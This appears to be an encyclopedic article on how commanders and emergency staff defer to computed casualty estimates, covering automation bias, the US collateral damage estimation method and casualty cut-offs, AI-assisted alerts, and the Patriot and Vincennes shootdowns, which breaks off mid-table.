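# Deference to AI-generated casualty and harm estimates in military and emergency decisions

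## How a computed harm estimate enters a decision

A harm estimate is a computed figure or category for the deaths, injuries or damage that an action or event will cause or has caused. Military planners use one to forecast how many civilians an air strike would kill. Disaster agencies use one in the first hours after an earthquake, before anyone has counted the dead, and ambulance services use software that estimates how likely it is that a caller is describing a cardiac arrest. The estimate normally reaches the person in charge through a decision support system, which is software that provides information or a recommendation but leaves the formal decision to that person. People disagree about how much of the decision that person still makes in practice.

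The software that produces these figures may apply fixed rules, which always turn the same inputs into the same output, or use statistical models, which are equations that researchers have fitted to records of past events. It may also use machine learning, in which the computer builds its own model from a large set of examples. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study of such systems in war that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, explains how the difference affects users. A person can follow a fixed rule from input to output, but a machine-learning system's assumptions are contained in up to millions of parameters that nobody wrote down, and it may be unclear why the system produced a given result. People also defer to simpler machines, and much of the classic evidence comes from cockpit aids that contained no machine learning.

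### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app's directions into a lake. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A driver who sees no blind-spot warning, for example, may change lanes without looking and hit a motorcycle.

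French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe two flight-simulator studies that measured these errors. In one, people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while people without an aid noticed 97% of the same problems. In the other, an electronic checklist recommended shutting down one engine although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with one quarter of the crews using a paper checklist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have also found the same effect in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

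Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that following a bad output is automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, meaning that someone with the right expertise could have recognised it with reasonable effort. A pilot who obeys a faulty instruction when nothing on the panel contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. If an organisation gives its staff so many outputs to approve that nobody could check them, Jovchevski and colleagues would call the resulting errors wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. They suggest that Lavender, an Israeli system for listing suspected militants, may be such a case.

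Algorithm aversion, the opposite of excessive trust, is the rejection of a machine's output when it is at least as reliable as the alternative. It often begins after people see the machine make a mistake, and it can persist even when the machine demonstrably outperforms them. Holland Michel gives the example of an operator who ignores a correct warning that civilians may be near a target because the system's earlier warnings were false alarms. This distrust is as dangerous to the civilians as excessive trust would be.

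Calibrated reliance lies between the two. It means following a machine's output to the degree that its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. A blast model that leaves out secondary explosions may be accurate enough for a strike on a car on an empty road but badly wrong for one on a bomb workshop in a crowded district. The planner has to know what the model omits and recognize when the omission matters, and an average accuracy rate does not help much with that.

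### Where the estimate displaces judgement

An estimate can take over a decision at four points, the first of which is when software determines which options the decision-maker sees. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined but plausible sequence. Analysts ask a system for targets and receive a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate (a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects). An analyst picks one, and the system proposes pairings of aircraft and munition. Then the target prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead, and the system returns a plan with a larger blast radius and a higher risk to bystanders. The commander and a military lawyer weigh that added risk against the chance that the target escapes.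 They have a real choice, but somebody else's software has assembled the options, and these include waiting a day or not striking at all only if a person adds them.

Once the figure is on the screen, it also shifts the person's own estimate toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Casualty estimation closely resembles a task in pathology, judging by eye what percentage of the cells in a sample are cancerous. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 trained experts made 560 such estimates with AI assistance. In 67 of them, the experts dropped their own independent assessment and adopted the AI's. Switching improved the answer in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all the estimates, the expert had been right and switched to a wrong answer.

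Many organisations then compare the estimate with a fixed threshold. In the military, this is the casualty cut-off, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval or may not go ahead. Using a threshold treats a rough estimate as if it were precise. If the cut-off is ten, plans with forecasts of nine and eleven are handled differently, even when the model's error is far larger than two. A threshold also gives staff a reason to lower the estimate, and Holland Michel reports that planners may adjust a strike plan until the computed harm falls. They may do so in good faith, since a smaller bomb does endanger fewer people, but the adjusting can distract them from asking whether to strike at all.

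Last, people can use the estimate to justify a decision afterwards. A printout showing that a weapon's blast would not reach a nearby house can serve as proof of diligence, even if the tool had no way to account for a family that had just walked into the yard. People can use a system this way without believing in it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable at predicting behaviour but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. This kind of deference arises because the institution requires people to give reasons only when they depart from the tool's output, not because of automation bias, so better training in statistics would do little to reduce it.

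### When people rely too much

Time pressure comes first in most lists of the causes of deference, but the evidence for it is weaker than that ranking suggests. In theory, people in a hurry have less attention to spare, and accepting a ready-made answer saves some of it. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, describes earlier findings as mixed, with some experiments showing more dependence on automation under time limits and others less. In the Rosbach experiment, time pressure did not make experts give in to bad advice more often, but it made their answers worse when they did. That could still matter greatly for a casualty estimate, because a larger error can mean more deaths. People who doubt their own ability also tend to seek more advice, so an inexperienced officer in a hurry may both rely more on the estimate and make larger errors when it is wrong.

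The evidence on workload is firmer. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants had to resolve conflicts that an automated system had missed. They were 1.75 times less likely to do so for each unit their workload rose above their own usual level, and 1.40 times less likely for each unit of increased fatigue. When they trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve the missed conflicts. This fits poorly with the common view that over-reliance is simply too much trust. The results suggest that tired, overloaded reviewers are a problem whatever they think of the software.

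High past accuracy is the most troublesome condition because everyone also wants the software to be accurate. Holland Michel notes that after a long run of correct outputs, operators tend to dismiss the possibility that the next one is wrong, even when they know the system's error rate. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same pattern among clinicians, who are least likely to catch errors when they are multitasking near the end of a shift with a system that has generally been reliable.

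Reviewers defer to a system partly out of laziness, but also because a larger share of their objections are wrong when the system is more accurate. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer notices 90% of a system's errors and wrongly suspects an error in 5% of its correct outputs. If the system errs 100 times in 1,000, the reviewer raises 90 justified objections and 45 mistaken ones, and is right in two thirds of the disagreements. If the system errs only 10 times in 1,000, the same reviewer raises 9 justified objections and about 50 mistaken ones, and is right in roughly 15% of the disagreements. The reviewer then reasonably learns to distrust their own objections, so the few real errors go through even though the reviewer noticed most of them.

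The remaining errors are concentrated in unusual cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a machine-learning system may still produce a confident wrong answer when a case is unlike its training examples. Reviewers rely on the system's good record in these cases too, although that record comes from ordinary cases and is least informative here.

The risk of deferring to a computed harm estimate is greater when the reviewer has no independent way to check it. A clinician can sometimes examine the patient again, but a commander looking at an estimate of the number of people inside a building often cannot see inside. If the software is the only source of that information, the commander has no other evidence to compare with its output. The commander may then depend entirely on the software without being biased in the strict sense, because there is no contrary evidence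 to neglect.

Drawing on earlier reviews, Jovchevski and colleagues report that bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting analysis, and when users get no indication of how confident it is in each case. A single number shown without its uncertainty closely fits that description. An estimate of "six civilians" could mean five to seven, or anything from none to forty. Adding a range only partly solves this problem. Holland Michel notes that dense displays of uncertainty can overload a decision-maker, and that no single indicator conveys well how uncertainties from several sources combine. The confidence figure can also be wrong. He cites a US Air Force targeting system whose supposed success rate was 90% but whose real rate was nearer 25%.

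### The forecast and the judgement of excess

In war, a collateral damage estimate informs a legal judgement. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, forbids an attack that may be expected to kill or injure civilians, damage civilian objects, or do some combination of these, to an extent "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". By April 2010, 169 states had joined the treaty, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who surveyed state practice, conclude that the rule is also customary law, both in wars between states and in civil wars, so it applies beyond the treaty's members.

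Article 57 adds the duty of precaution. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or keep it as low as feasible, and they must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians beforehand where circumstances permit. An ICRC expert report stresses that incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker has met the requirements of both proportionality and precaution. A low harm estimate therefore does not by itself make an attack lawful. If a strike would kill two civilians at noon and none at midnight, and waiting has no disadvantage, a planner who strikes at noon breaches the duty of precaution even if two deaths would not be excessive relative to the target's military value.

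The estimate is a factual forecast that could in principle be checked at the site afterwards. Deciding whether the expected harm is excessive requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit, and the treaty sets no rate of exchange between them. Five expected deaths might be proportionate in an attack on a launcher about to fire at a city and plainly excessive in an attack on a lone sentry, even if the forecast is perfect in both cases. The ICRC therefore holds that humans must make this determination, with software as one input among others, and a US Army course teaches that the collateral damage estimate is "not itself a decision". Disaster and ambulance services work under other rules, but they also have to make decisions that a forecast can't settle. A minister with a forecast of 2,000 deaths must still decide which of two stricken towns should get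 the only field hospital.

### Deferring to a machine that is right

Holland Michel considers a hard case in which a targeting system recommends a series of strikes and none of them harms a civilian. Nobody in the chain of command understands how the system works, but they trust it because of its record. He argues that the record alone cannot prove that they complied with the law. Jovchevski and colleagues supply most of the argument needed to support the intuition that something is wrong even in this case.

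They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which is negligence, a person follows the machine without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence, and may even have reached a different conclusion, but follows the machine anyway. They call this epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more authoritative than one's own simply because of its source.

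They argue that strong bias first of all damages the person's autonomy. A radiologist, for example, may see that a lung nodule has spiky edges, know that the patient smokes heavily, and judge that the nodule is probably not benign, yet still send the patient home because the software classed it as benign. That radiologist has acted against their own belief. They admit that this argument covers only confident operators. Someone unsure of the answer may defer rationally, and a single error is no reason to stop trusting a system that is better on the whole. For these cases they make a weaker claim, that a person who keeps deferring as errors accumulate fails to exercise the capacity to revise beliefs. They also blame the surroundings, arguing that an organisation that discourages disagreement and lets skills decay will in time produce staff who no longer see themselves as entitled to judge.

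Their other argument concerns duty and applies even when the output is correct. Organisations keep a human in a life-and-death decision so that somebody can answer for it with reasons about the case itself, such as who is in the building, what the strike would achieve, and why the risk to the people inside is justified. A person who defers instead gives the reason that the system has usually been right, which is a fact about the system and does not address the people under the bomb. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a fatal error made in this way morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon, because the human was there to exercise judgement and did not.

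The obvious objection is that a good record is often the best reason anyone has to accept a result. Doctors act on laboratory results that they could not reproduce, and the reviewer in the arithmetic above would do more harm by overruling the accurate system at every suspicion of error. In the pathology experiment, the experts did much the same thing in the 29 estimates that improved as in the 38 that got worse, and it seems odd to fault them for doing so when the estimates improved. The authors concede that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot check. They also accept that a person may follow the output after critical reflection, so long as he or she treats it as open to challenge and takes responsibility for the result.

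A commander with no better source may reasonably rely on a well-tested model's estimate of how many people a strike is likely to kill. This does not justify relying on the model to judge whether those deaths would be excessive. It has no track record on that question, because no later count of the dead could show that its judgment had been right.

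## The United States military's collateral damage estimate

Before a planned strike, American forces estimate the harm to civilians with a written procedure that staff can carry out by hand or with software. The latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), and its successor is classified. The procedure uses fixed rules and no machine learning. An analyst measures distances on an image of the target area, looks up values in tables and multiplies them. The values come from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models.

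The analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified the target, and stops if nobody has. The analyst then looks for civilians, protected buildings and hazards such as chemical plants within range of the weapon's effects. If there are any, the analyst looks for a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, that would spare them and still accomplish the mission. If that fails, the analyst estimates how many civilians the attack would kill or injure. The commander then judges whether this harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and whether a higher headquarters has to make the decision.

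The estimate's accuracy depends on identifying the target correctly. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs say that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If intelligence officers mistake a car full of aid workers for a car full of fighters, the analyst will count the bystanders near the car but not the people in it, and the estimate of civilian deaths will be too low even if it is accurate about the bystanders.

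### Drawing the hazard area

The analysis has up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally ends. If there are some, it is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon allow a smaller area.

The size of the area depends on the collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of the warhead's blast and fragments with the error in where the weapon might land. That error has two sources, the weapon's inaccuracy and uncertainty about the target's position. The specialists who compile the tables express each as the radius of a circle that should contain the true point 90% of the time, then combine the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 15 feet and 20 feet,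 for example, give a total error of 25 feet. The specialists round the final radii up, which makes the estimate more cautious.

Suppose a house stands 300 feet from an enemy command post (all distances here are invented). Level 1 uses a single radius that covers almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory, say 2,000 feet, so the house is well inside. Level 2 covers only precision-guided weapons, which might reduce the radius to 1,200 feet. At Level 3 the analyst picks a particular warhead and fuze. A bomb that explodes on the surface might have a radius of 600 feet. A delayed fuze, which lets the same bomb bury itself before exploding, might reduce the radius to 350 feet, which still includes the house.

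Level 4 requires most weapons to explode underground or inside the target building. It also assumes that nearby civilians are indoors, where walls give them some protection from fragments. The main danger to them is then blast damage to the building they are in, which extends over a shorter distance, say 120 feet. The house is now outside the radius, so the estimate is "low", provided the crew uses that bomb, or one with a smaller radius, with a delayed fuze.

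A strike rated "low" can still hurt people. At Levels 1 to 3, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing on open ground has a less than 10% chance of a serious wound. A low result at Levels 1 to 4 also includes no estimate of the number of casualties, so there is no forecast to compare later with the count of dead and injured.

### The casualty figure

Level 5 is for targets that the earlier levels could not clear. Some others go there automatically, including "dual-use" targets, which serve both military and civilian purposes. For each affected building or outdoor gathering place, the analyst computes:

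casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors, multiplied by the share of the building within the radius. The density, in people per 1,000 square feet, comes from a table with rows for building types, such as village houses, schools, hospitals and restaurants, and columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The table is blank in the public edition. Each regional command is responsible for its own figures, and staff can replace them with better local intelligence if they have it.

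The casualty factor is the share of people present who are likely to be killed or injured, and it is always either 1 or 0.25. For a building near a guided bomb that explodes underground, the factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

Suppose an apartment building measures 60 by 40 feet and has three floors, for a total of 7,200 square feet, and a quarter of it, or 1,800 square feet, lies in the outer half of the radius. With invented densities of 5 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 10 by night, 9 people are in the affected part by day and 18 by night. Multiplying by 0.25 gives 2.25 and 4.5 casualties, which the analyst rounds up to 3 and 5. If one corner of the building reached into the inner half, the estimates would jump to 9 and 18 even if the affected area hardly changed, although the effects of a real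 blast don't change abruptly at that boundary.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that nobody should present the estimate as a precise "casualty count", and they require analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the techniques they used to reduce the harm. But the standard reporting format has room for only a single number each for day, night and special events, not a range.

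### What the method leaves out

Collateral damage estimates do not include people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as pedestrians or drivers on a nearby road. The Joint Chiefs describe the estimates as "perishable", because an empty street may fill with people between the analysis and the strike. If the newest available image of the area is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk.

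The procedure also assumes that the weapon will work as designed. It ignores secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off a weapons cache. The tables assume rolling terrain with soft soil, although the effects can reach significantly further on flat open ground. The estimate counts people inside the target building only if the analyst has classified the building as dual-use or knows of human shields there, so it leaves out a family hiding in the cellar of a house listed as a fighting position.

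When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew can make a "field" estimate instead, usually a judgement given over the radio. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method. Many direct-fire weapons, such as tank guns and the smaller guns on aircraft, do not require an estimate.

Some of the simplifications raise the figure. The density tables use standard maximum densities, and the analyst rounds the final total up. The list of omissions is therefore not enough to determine whether the forecasts are too low on balance.

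### The casualty cut-off

At Level 5 the analyst compares the casualty figure with the casualty cut-off in the operation's rules. The president or the defence secretary sets the cut-off, and if neither has, the commander of American forces in the region may set it. If the figure is above the cut-off only at night, the target is approved for "day attack only". The apartment building above would fall into this category if the cut-off were 4. If the figure is above the cut-off at all times, the estimate is "high", and the strike needs approval from the defence secretary or the president unless they have delegated that power.

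The meaning of "low" therefore depends on the campaign's cut-off. A forecast of 12 casualties is low if the cut-off is 15 and high if it is 10. An officer who sees only the label learns who has to approve the strike, but not how many people it might hurt. A strike below the cut-off must still be proportionate, but the procedure no longer requires anyone senior to check that it is.

Peter Gersten described the origin of the cut-off to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper. He ran an American drone operations cell in 2001 and later became a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. A military lawyer in Florida blocked the strike because four unidentified people were with him. Gersten was sure that they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later,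 the regional command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that a general could answer such objections with "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in" (NCV is the military's abbreviation for the cut-off). On this account, the cut-off was meant to end such arguments, and it would have made it unnecessary to identify the four people with Omar.

The documented values vary widely. The limit was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target, and Gersten contrasts a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden with zero for a low-level commander.

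Higher approval was not always much of a check. Gersten says that when he needed a cut-off of 15 for a strike, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then the regional commander, in the middle of the night, and that Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. This is one officer's recollection, which he shares approvingly as an example of a commander trusting a subordinate's judgement. But it suggests that a strike above the threshold could be referred to a higher commander without that commander making his own assessment of it.

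Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sees the cut-off as part of a longer trend in which militaries turn legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds and statistical models. Her other examples include blast-radius calculations, tables that score the risk to civilians, and lists of targets. Before 2001, according to Gersten, proportionality was largely a judgement call by the commander, and sometimes by the pilot or tank crew. Drones changed this by showing many people the same picture and giving them time to argue about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) replaced a 2007 manual on estimating damage and casualties, and by 2011 the cut-off had its official name.

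Dorsey argues that AI decision support is the next step in this trend. She worries that it adds speed and scale to a practice that already encourages commanders to treat proportionality as a calculation and do less of the reasoning in words that the law requires. The history above partly supports her, since a number was replacing an argument years before any AI was involved. However, the trend has not been uniform. The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, saying that it was neither effective nor useful, but kept the estimate. Israel, meanwhile, has used its own casualty thresholds in Gaza.

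Some of the cut-off's strongest defenders work to protect civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without a number, or something like it, commanders don't have to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs lead to better outcomes for civilians. The retired general David Deptula, however, argued that a cut-off of zero is far stricter than the law requires and prolongs the war, which gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

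Holewinski and Dorsey both worry about commanders who do not think enough about civilians, but they differ on how a number affects this. A cut-off of zero requires discussion whenever the forecast is one or more, while a cut-off of 30 lets a forecast of 25 through without discussion. The protective effect that Woods describes probably depends on a low cut-off.

### Why a cut-off selects underestimates

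A cut-off has a statistical side effect even when the estimates are right on average. In an invented example, planners are considering strikes on 100 buildings, of which 50 hold 10 people each and 50 hold 30 each. The estimates are wrong for 20% of each group, so ten buildings with 10 people get an estimate of 30, and ten buildings with 30 people get an estimate of 10. The errors cancel out, so the estimated total of 2,000 people is correct.

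With a cut-off of 20, the commander approves strikes on the 50 buildings estimated to hold 10 people each, or 500 in total. Of these, 40 do hold 10 people, but the other 10 hold 30, so the true total is 700, which is 40% more than estimated. The estimates for the rejected buildings are too high, totaling 1,500 people when the true number is 1,300, but nobody discovers this error because those buildings are not bombed.

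This happens even if nobody cheats, because a building is more likely to be approved when its estimate is too low than when it is too high. A planner who understood the problem would read an estimate of 10 as 14, the true average for buildings with that estimate, and an estimate of 30 as 26.

The problem gets worse if a second estimator, equally accurate but with independent errors, also assesses every building and the planner uses the lower figure. On average, 66 buildings now pass. Their estimates add up to 660 people, but the buildings hold 1,020. Planners who adjust a strike until the computed harm falls can have the same problem, since some of their plans will pass only because the estimate is too low.

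Without the cut-off, this effect would be weaker but would not disappear, because any commander who approves strikes more readily when the figure is low will still select underestimates. In real campaigns, the cautious rounding and the maximum densities might offset some or all of the effect. Testing this would require comparing the forecasts with what happened.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Critics say the Pentagon has not made that comparison. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that he had not seen it done in more than 20 years of work on the subject. He said that investigations on the ground had taken place in Afghanistan but stopped in 2015. He recalled that his own team used old census figures to estimate how many Iraqis were in an area. A Pentagon spokesman replied that many things affect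 civilian casualties, including what the enemy does, so it is generally not practical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool.

Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, rejected this, saying that such statistics were both practical and necessary because predicted and actual harm differ. The Pentagon is right that a bad outcome does not by itself prove that the estimate was bad, which is a reason to collect data on many outcomes, as weather forecasters do. The data would also benefit the military. Defense Daily reports the argument that if the estimates are systematically too high, correcting them would let commanders carry out strikes that they now wrongly avoid.

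In 2021 the New York Times published the Pentagon's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. These files are the closest thing to a public record of outcomes, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate for the forecasts, because each assessment began with a report that civilians had been hurt. A strike that was forecast to cause five casualties but hurt nobody would not be in the files, and neither would a strike whose victims nobody reported.

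A strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how several of the method's omissions can combine. According to Defense Daily's summary of the military's account, an American aircraft dropped a bomb with a delayed fuze on a building to kill two snipers on the second floor. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigator concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

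The method could not count secondary explosions or undetected people inside the target. The delayed fuze is also a standard technique for protecting civilians, because the walls of the target building absorb fragments that might hit the neighbours, but it does not protect people inside the building. Somebody who knew that the building was full could have prevented these deaths, whereas a more accurate blast model would not have.

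### What AI could add

The best argument for AI here is that it could give analysts information they lack without taking over their judgement. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report from the American research organisation CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) start from an analysis of several thousand real incidents and ask which causes of harm software could address. They propose software that recognises objects in video and alerts operators when somebody new enters the target area. It would watch the surroundings while the operators concentrate on the target, and so could detect the passers-by whom the estimate leaves out.

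Another proposal addresses outdated estimates. Software would compare the images the analyst used with newer ones taken just before the strike and flag differences. A tired operator could easily miss two extra cars outside a house, which might mean that visitors have arrived. Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest software that detects when the crew has started following the wrong vehicle, and software that recognises symbols such as the red cross. The Australian military has tested symbol recognition in field experiments.

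These alerts would give the operator a reason to stop and look again while there is still time to call off the strike. They would be especially useful against misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that a precision-guided bomb does not protect civilians if the crew has mistaken them for the enemy, whereas an alert that the vehicle has changed might correct the mistake. They also apply their proposals to an American drone strike in Kabul and find that AI might have helped avert the harm. This is weaker evidence than a trial would provide, because knowing what went wrong makes it easier to pick the right alert.

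The software that the Pentagon has described publicly is less ambitious. An older program called DCiDE helped analysts with the collateral damage estimate, and a newer one, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, has absorbed it. The Pentagon says the newer program makes the process more streamlined and automated, but it told Defense Daily that it saw no need for statistics on how well either program works. Automating the calculation will not remove errors that come from the density table. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, is closer to the technology that the CNA alerts would need.

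The main risk with alerts is an error of omission, as in the flight-simulator study. Operators may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nobody is there. A camera above Mosul could not have shown the inside of the building, and the lack of an alert might have made the officer more confident. Before adopting such a system, a military should test how many civilians operators miss with and without it, including civilians the software cannot detect.

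Operators also need time to act on a warning. The ICRC notes that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. If commanders use the time the software saves to approve more strikes, nobody may be free to look at an alert when it arrives.

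## Air-defence shootdowns: the Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

A planner who doubts a collateral damage estimate can often wait for better information, but an air-defence crew may have only a minute before an incoming missile arrives. Official inquiries have examined some of these crews' mistakes in unusual detail. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The systems in these cases tracked objects in the air and helped crews decide which were dangerous. They used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and they did not estimate casualties.

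A threat label implies roughly how many people are aboard. A missile has nobody aboard, a fighter carries one or two people, and an airliner may carry hundreds. A crew that accepts the wrong label therefore also misjudges how many people it is about to kill.

### The two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, the Patriot's role in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It was not assigned to engage aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

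The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just started to descend, at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, and the descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's radar display showed a missile symbol coming directly towards them. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

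The criteria were very broad because the people who programmed them had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Much less is public about the F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names its pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board says that one of the two aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not describe what the Patriot crew that fired on the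 F/A-18 saw or how long they had. Judgements about how Patriot crews behaved therefore rest mostly on the Tornado case.

### Automation bias and the other causes

There is good evidence that the US Army encouraged Patriot crews to rely on the system. The British inquiry found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and spent too little time on threats specific to Iraq and on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board likewise found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

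The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Suppose the software recognised every missile and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate). It would then have produced about four false alarms and nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one warning in 200 would have been wrong, and a crew could reasonably have trusted the same software much more.

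It is harder to show that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had automation bias in the strict sense, because that requires contrary evidence within reach. Their second source, the IFF query, got no reply, which seemed to confirm the computer's classification of the aircraft as a missile. But the lack of a reply was also one of the characteristics the computer used to classify missiles, so a crew who took it as confirmation were partly counting the same evidence twice.

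The Tornado did not answer because of a fault on board. Ground staff had tested its encrypted IFF successfully before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The aircrew had procedures for flying with a broken transponder but could use them only if they knew it was broken.

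The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry said this made the accident more likely, though a transponder without power might not have answered that query either. The American failure extended beyond this battery. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode performed "very poorly" in the war and had done so in many earlier training exercises. The armed forces therefore had reason to know that an aircraft's failure to reply was weak evidence that it was hostile.

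The crew had little else to consult because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at anything that met the missile criteria.

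Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. Automation bias fits best with the factor covering firing doctrine and training, but even there the army that taught crews to trust the system's label is more at fault than the crew who had a minute to question it. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the label had been right.

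### What Aegis recorded and what the Vincennes crew reported

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system of radar, computers, displays and missiles. The main source on its use that day is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his team had both the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, so they could compare the recorded data with what the crew said they saw.

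On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns had jammed, and sharp turns at 30 knots were throwing books and equipment onto the floor of the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both its air force and airlines. Flight 655 took off from there 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles, and about seven minutes later two missiles hit it.

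The recordings and the crew's reports differed on nearly everything that might have distinguished an airliner from a fighter:

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode III, the civilian mode, code 6760 throughout | Mode II, a military mode, code 1100 |
| Altitude | Rising steadily, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Falling in the last minute; several people later recalled 7,800 feet |
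| Speed | Rising gradually, to about 385 knots | Rising; later accounts gave about 445 knots |
| Course | Nearly steady, inside a civilian air corridor | Veering into an attack position |
| Aircraft type | No automatic identification | F-14 |

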